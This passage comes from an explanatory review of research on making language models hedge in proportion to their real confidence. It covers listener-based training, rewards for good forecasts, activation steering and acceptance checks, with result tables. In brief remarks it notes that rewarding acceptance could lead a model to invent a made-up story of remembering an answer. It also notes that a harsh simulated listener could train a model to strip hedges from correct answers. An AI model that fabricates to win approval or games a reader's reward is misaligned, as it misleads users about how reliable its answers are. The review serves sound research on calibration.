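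The training also affected the model's tone. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered correctly and added "Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find this off-putting. Rewarding acceptance could also encourage the model to invent details, since a made-up story about remembering the answer from school would count as a success whenever the answer was right.

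#### Rewarding good forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, train a model to write whole paragraphs that help a reader estimate probabilities. In the first stage, Llama 2 7B writes eight paragraphs on the same topic. Claude 2 then summarizes them in one paragraph, stating confidence in each claim based on how many of the eight made it. The researchers train Llama 2 7B on 10,000 such summaries.

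In the second stage, another language model rewords a trivia question as a request for a paragraph on its subject, and the model in training writes the paragraph. A simulated reader then uses the paragraph to assign a probability to each possible answer, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. Using a large model as the reader for every paragraph would take a lot of compute, so two smaller models imitate it, one listing the possible answers and the other estimating their probabilities.

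Suppose the capital is Nouakchott with a probability of 70% and Nouadhibou otherwise. The researchers never let a probability fall below 0.0001 in the reward, so the averages are:

| What the paragraph says | Average reward |
|---|---|
| It's Nouakchott | −2.76 |
| I'm 70% sure it's Nouakchott | −3.01 |
| It's 70% likely to be Nouakchott and 30% likely to be Nouadhibou | −0.61 |

Stating 70% confidence without naming an alternative gets a slightly lower reward than expressing no doubt, because it gives the reader no reason to assign any probability to Nouadhibou. Naming the alternative gets a much higher reward and is also more useful to someone who has to check the answer.

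The main baseline is a model of the same kind that was rewarded in training for including the right answer. People read the paragraphs in the trivia test, and Claude 2 simulated the readers in the other two.

| Training | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: calibration error | Biomedical questions: calibration error | Biographies: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward for right answers | 59.6% | 0.404 | 0.620 | 0.601 |
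| summaries only | 57.4% | 0.163 | 0.389 | 0.301 |
| summaries, then reward for good forecasts | 60.1% | 0.116 | 0.342 | 0.266 |

The first row makes the improvement look larger than it is, because that model states nearly everything without hedging. Readers therefore assign it a confidence of 100%, and its calibration error equals its error rate. Adding "I'm 60% sure" to every answer would remove nearly all of that error. But the trained models used a wide range of confidence levels, and their answers were more accurate when they expressed more confidence. The second row is a harder baseline, and training with the reward for forecasts improved on it in every test.

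The paragraphs are stiff, with phrases like "I also think with 50% likelihood that he has designed cars". They also often use percentages, which are easier for a reader to interpret than "probably", so the results are weaker evidence about ordinary hedges.

#### When real readers react differently

A simulated listener can interpret a hedge differently from people. Most people in Zhou and colleagues' experiment would rely on an answer that began "I'm fairly certain it's". If the simulated listener rejected such answers, LACIE would count a wrong answer with this opening as a success. A listener that penalizes hedges as strongly as some AI judges do would also train the model to remove mild hedges from right answers so that the listener accepts them.

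The human tests offer only limited reassurance. Band and colleagues told crowdworkers to interpret the paragraphs literally and ignore what they already knew. From 117 applicants, they chose 15 who did well on unambiguous examples, then dropped five whose judgments no longer agreed well with Claude's. The remaining ten were more likely than ordinary readers to interpret text as the simulated reader did.

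Both simulated readers also score each answer independently of earlier ones. A person who has caught a chatbot in a confident error may distrust its later answers, but neither method's reward includes this loss of trust or the reader's option of looking up the answer.

Developers could fit the simulated reader to data from their actual users, separately for each language, and test the result with a reader that played no part in training. Zhou and colleagues suggest having people play a short game like the one with Marvin in the setting where the model will be used, then adjusting the model's wording based on how they respond.

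### Steering the model's activations

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) add a hedging direction to a language model's activations, which changes its wording without retraining. This is almost the reverse of removing such a direction from a reward model.

They find the direction the same way, by comparing average activations between questions whose answers an AI judge rated as doubtful and questions whose answers it rated as confident. Adding this direction makes the model express more doubt, and subtracting it makes it express less. A direction found on one trivia dataset also worked on two others.

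When a detector flags an answer as a likely error, the method adds the direction with a strength of

estimated uncertainty − expressed doubt

The method estimates uncertainty from how widely the meanings of repeated answers vary. It then subtracts the uncertainty expressed by the model's usual wording to get the strength of the adjustment. If the estimate is 0.8 and the usual wording expresses 0.1, the strength is 0.7. Negative values become zero, so the method can add missing hedges but can't remove unnecessary ones.

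| Model | Wrong and confident | Wrong in any wording | Right | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

Confident errors fell by 10.1 points for the smaller Llama model. Wrong answers of any kind fell by 6.7 points, mainly because the model refused more questions, so only the remaining 3.4 points are errors that it still made but now hedged. For the larger Llama model, hedging accounts for just over half of the drop in confident errors.

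Ji and colleagues also added random directions of the same strength as a control. On TriviaQA, the random directions reduced the smaller Llama model's confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, and the hedging direction reduced them to 19.0%, so most of the benefit there came from disturbing the model in any direction. On another dataset, Natural Questions, the random directions reduced these errors from 40.2% to 35.2%, and the hedging direction reduced them much further, to 26.2%.

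Steering is easy to adjust or turn off, but it requires access to the model's activations and an estimate of uncertainty for every question. Estimating uncertainty with a probe instead of repeated answers takes less computation but weakens the effect. The experiments covered only short answers. In a longer response, steering would need to add doubt to some claims and not others.

### Comparing the methods

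The studies measure success differently, so the results in this table aren't a ranking.

| Method | Data needed | Main cost | Match between words and confidence or facts | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited preference pairs | pairs labeled by confidence or correctness | labeling, then ordinary preference training | untested | depends on the examples |
| Fine-tuning with FUT | questions only | about 18 GPU-hours | faithfulness 0.52 → 0.78 on PopQA | repetitive, and often denies its own answer |
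| LACIE | questions with answers, and a simulated listener | 100,000 sampled answers, then DPO | listener favors right answers over wrong ones 54% → 74% of the time | varied, sometimes rude |
| Reward for forecasts | about 70,000 questions with answers, and a simulated reader | reinforcement learning on eight GPUs | readers' calibration error 0.116 | many percentages |
| Steering | examples of doubtful and confident answers, and access to activations | an uncertainty estimate for every question | correlation between doubt and uncertainty 0.34 → 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B | depends on the model, with more refusals |

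FUT is the easiest to try because it needs no answer key, although its phrase list needs work. Rewarding forecasts makes the most sense for long answers that readers will use to make decisions. If a model hedges far too little, developers can use steering to find out quickly whether it can express doubt at all before they pay for training.

### Acceptance checks

Before adopting any of these methods, a developer should check that the model still gives the same answers. If 40 of 1,000 answers change from right to wrong and 20 change from wrong to right, accuracy has fallen by 2 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 3.5. The developer should count refusals separately. The grader should also check whether the response offers the correct name as its answer. Eikema and colleagues count a response as right if it contains the correct name, so "It is impossible that the capital is Nouakchott"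 would count as right.

A model's accuracy can stay the same even if its confidence changes. To check for this, Eikema and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question before and after training, grouped them by meaning, and compared how often each meaning appeared. If Nouakchott falls from 14 of 20 answers to 12 and Nouadhibou rises from 6 to 8, 10% of the answers have shifted. Two batches from the same model also differ by chance, so the researchers measured that difference for comparison.

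A model should concentrate its hedges on weak claims. Suppose it makes 1,000 claims, 200 of them weak (confidence below 0.5), and hedges 240. If it hedges 160 of the weak claims and 80 of the others, it hedges 80% of the weak claims and 10% of the rest, so a hedge is a useful warning. If the same 240 hedges were spread evenly, they would cover 24% of each group, and a reader couldn't use them to identify weak claims. The developer should measure confidence again after training, since training may have changed it.

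The test questions should include tasks unlike the training data. After training with the reward for forecasts, the calibration error was 0.108 on trivia with Claude as the reader, but 0.342 on biomedical questions. Long answers, other languages and questions with false premises all need separate tests. So do requests that don't call for hedging, such as rewriting a sentence, because the model may have learned to hedge everywhere.

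Finally, the developer should repeat these checks after any later preference training. Suppose the model now hedges 80% of its weak claims and 10% of the others, and hedged answers win 43% of comparisons in the new preference data, as in the invented audit. With β = 0.1, these rates would fall to about 19% and 0.7%. Training the hedges last would prevent this only until the next update. A more lasting solution is to include pairs labeled by confidence in every later round, with new labels each time, because the model may have learned some of the facts it used to guess.
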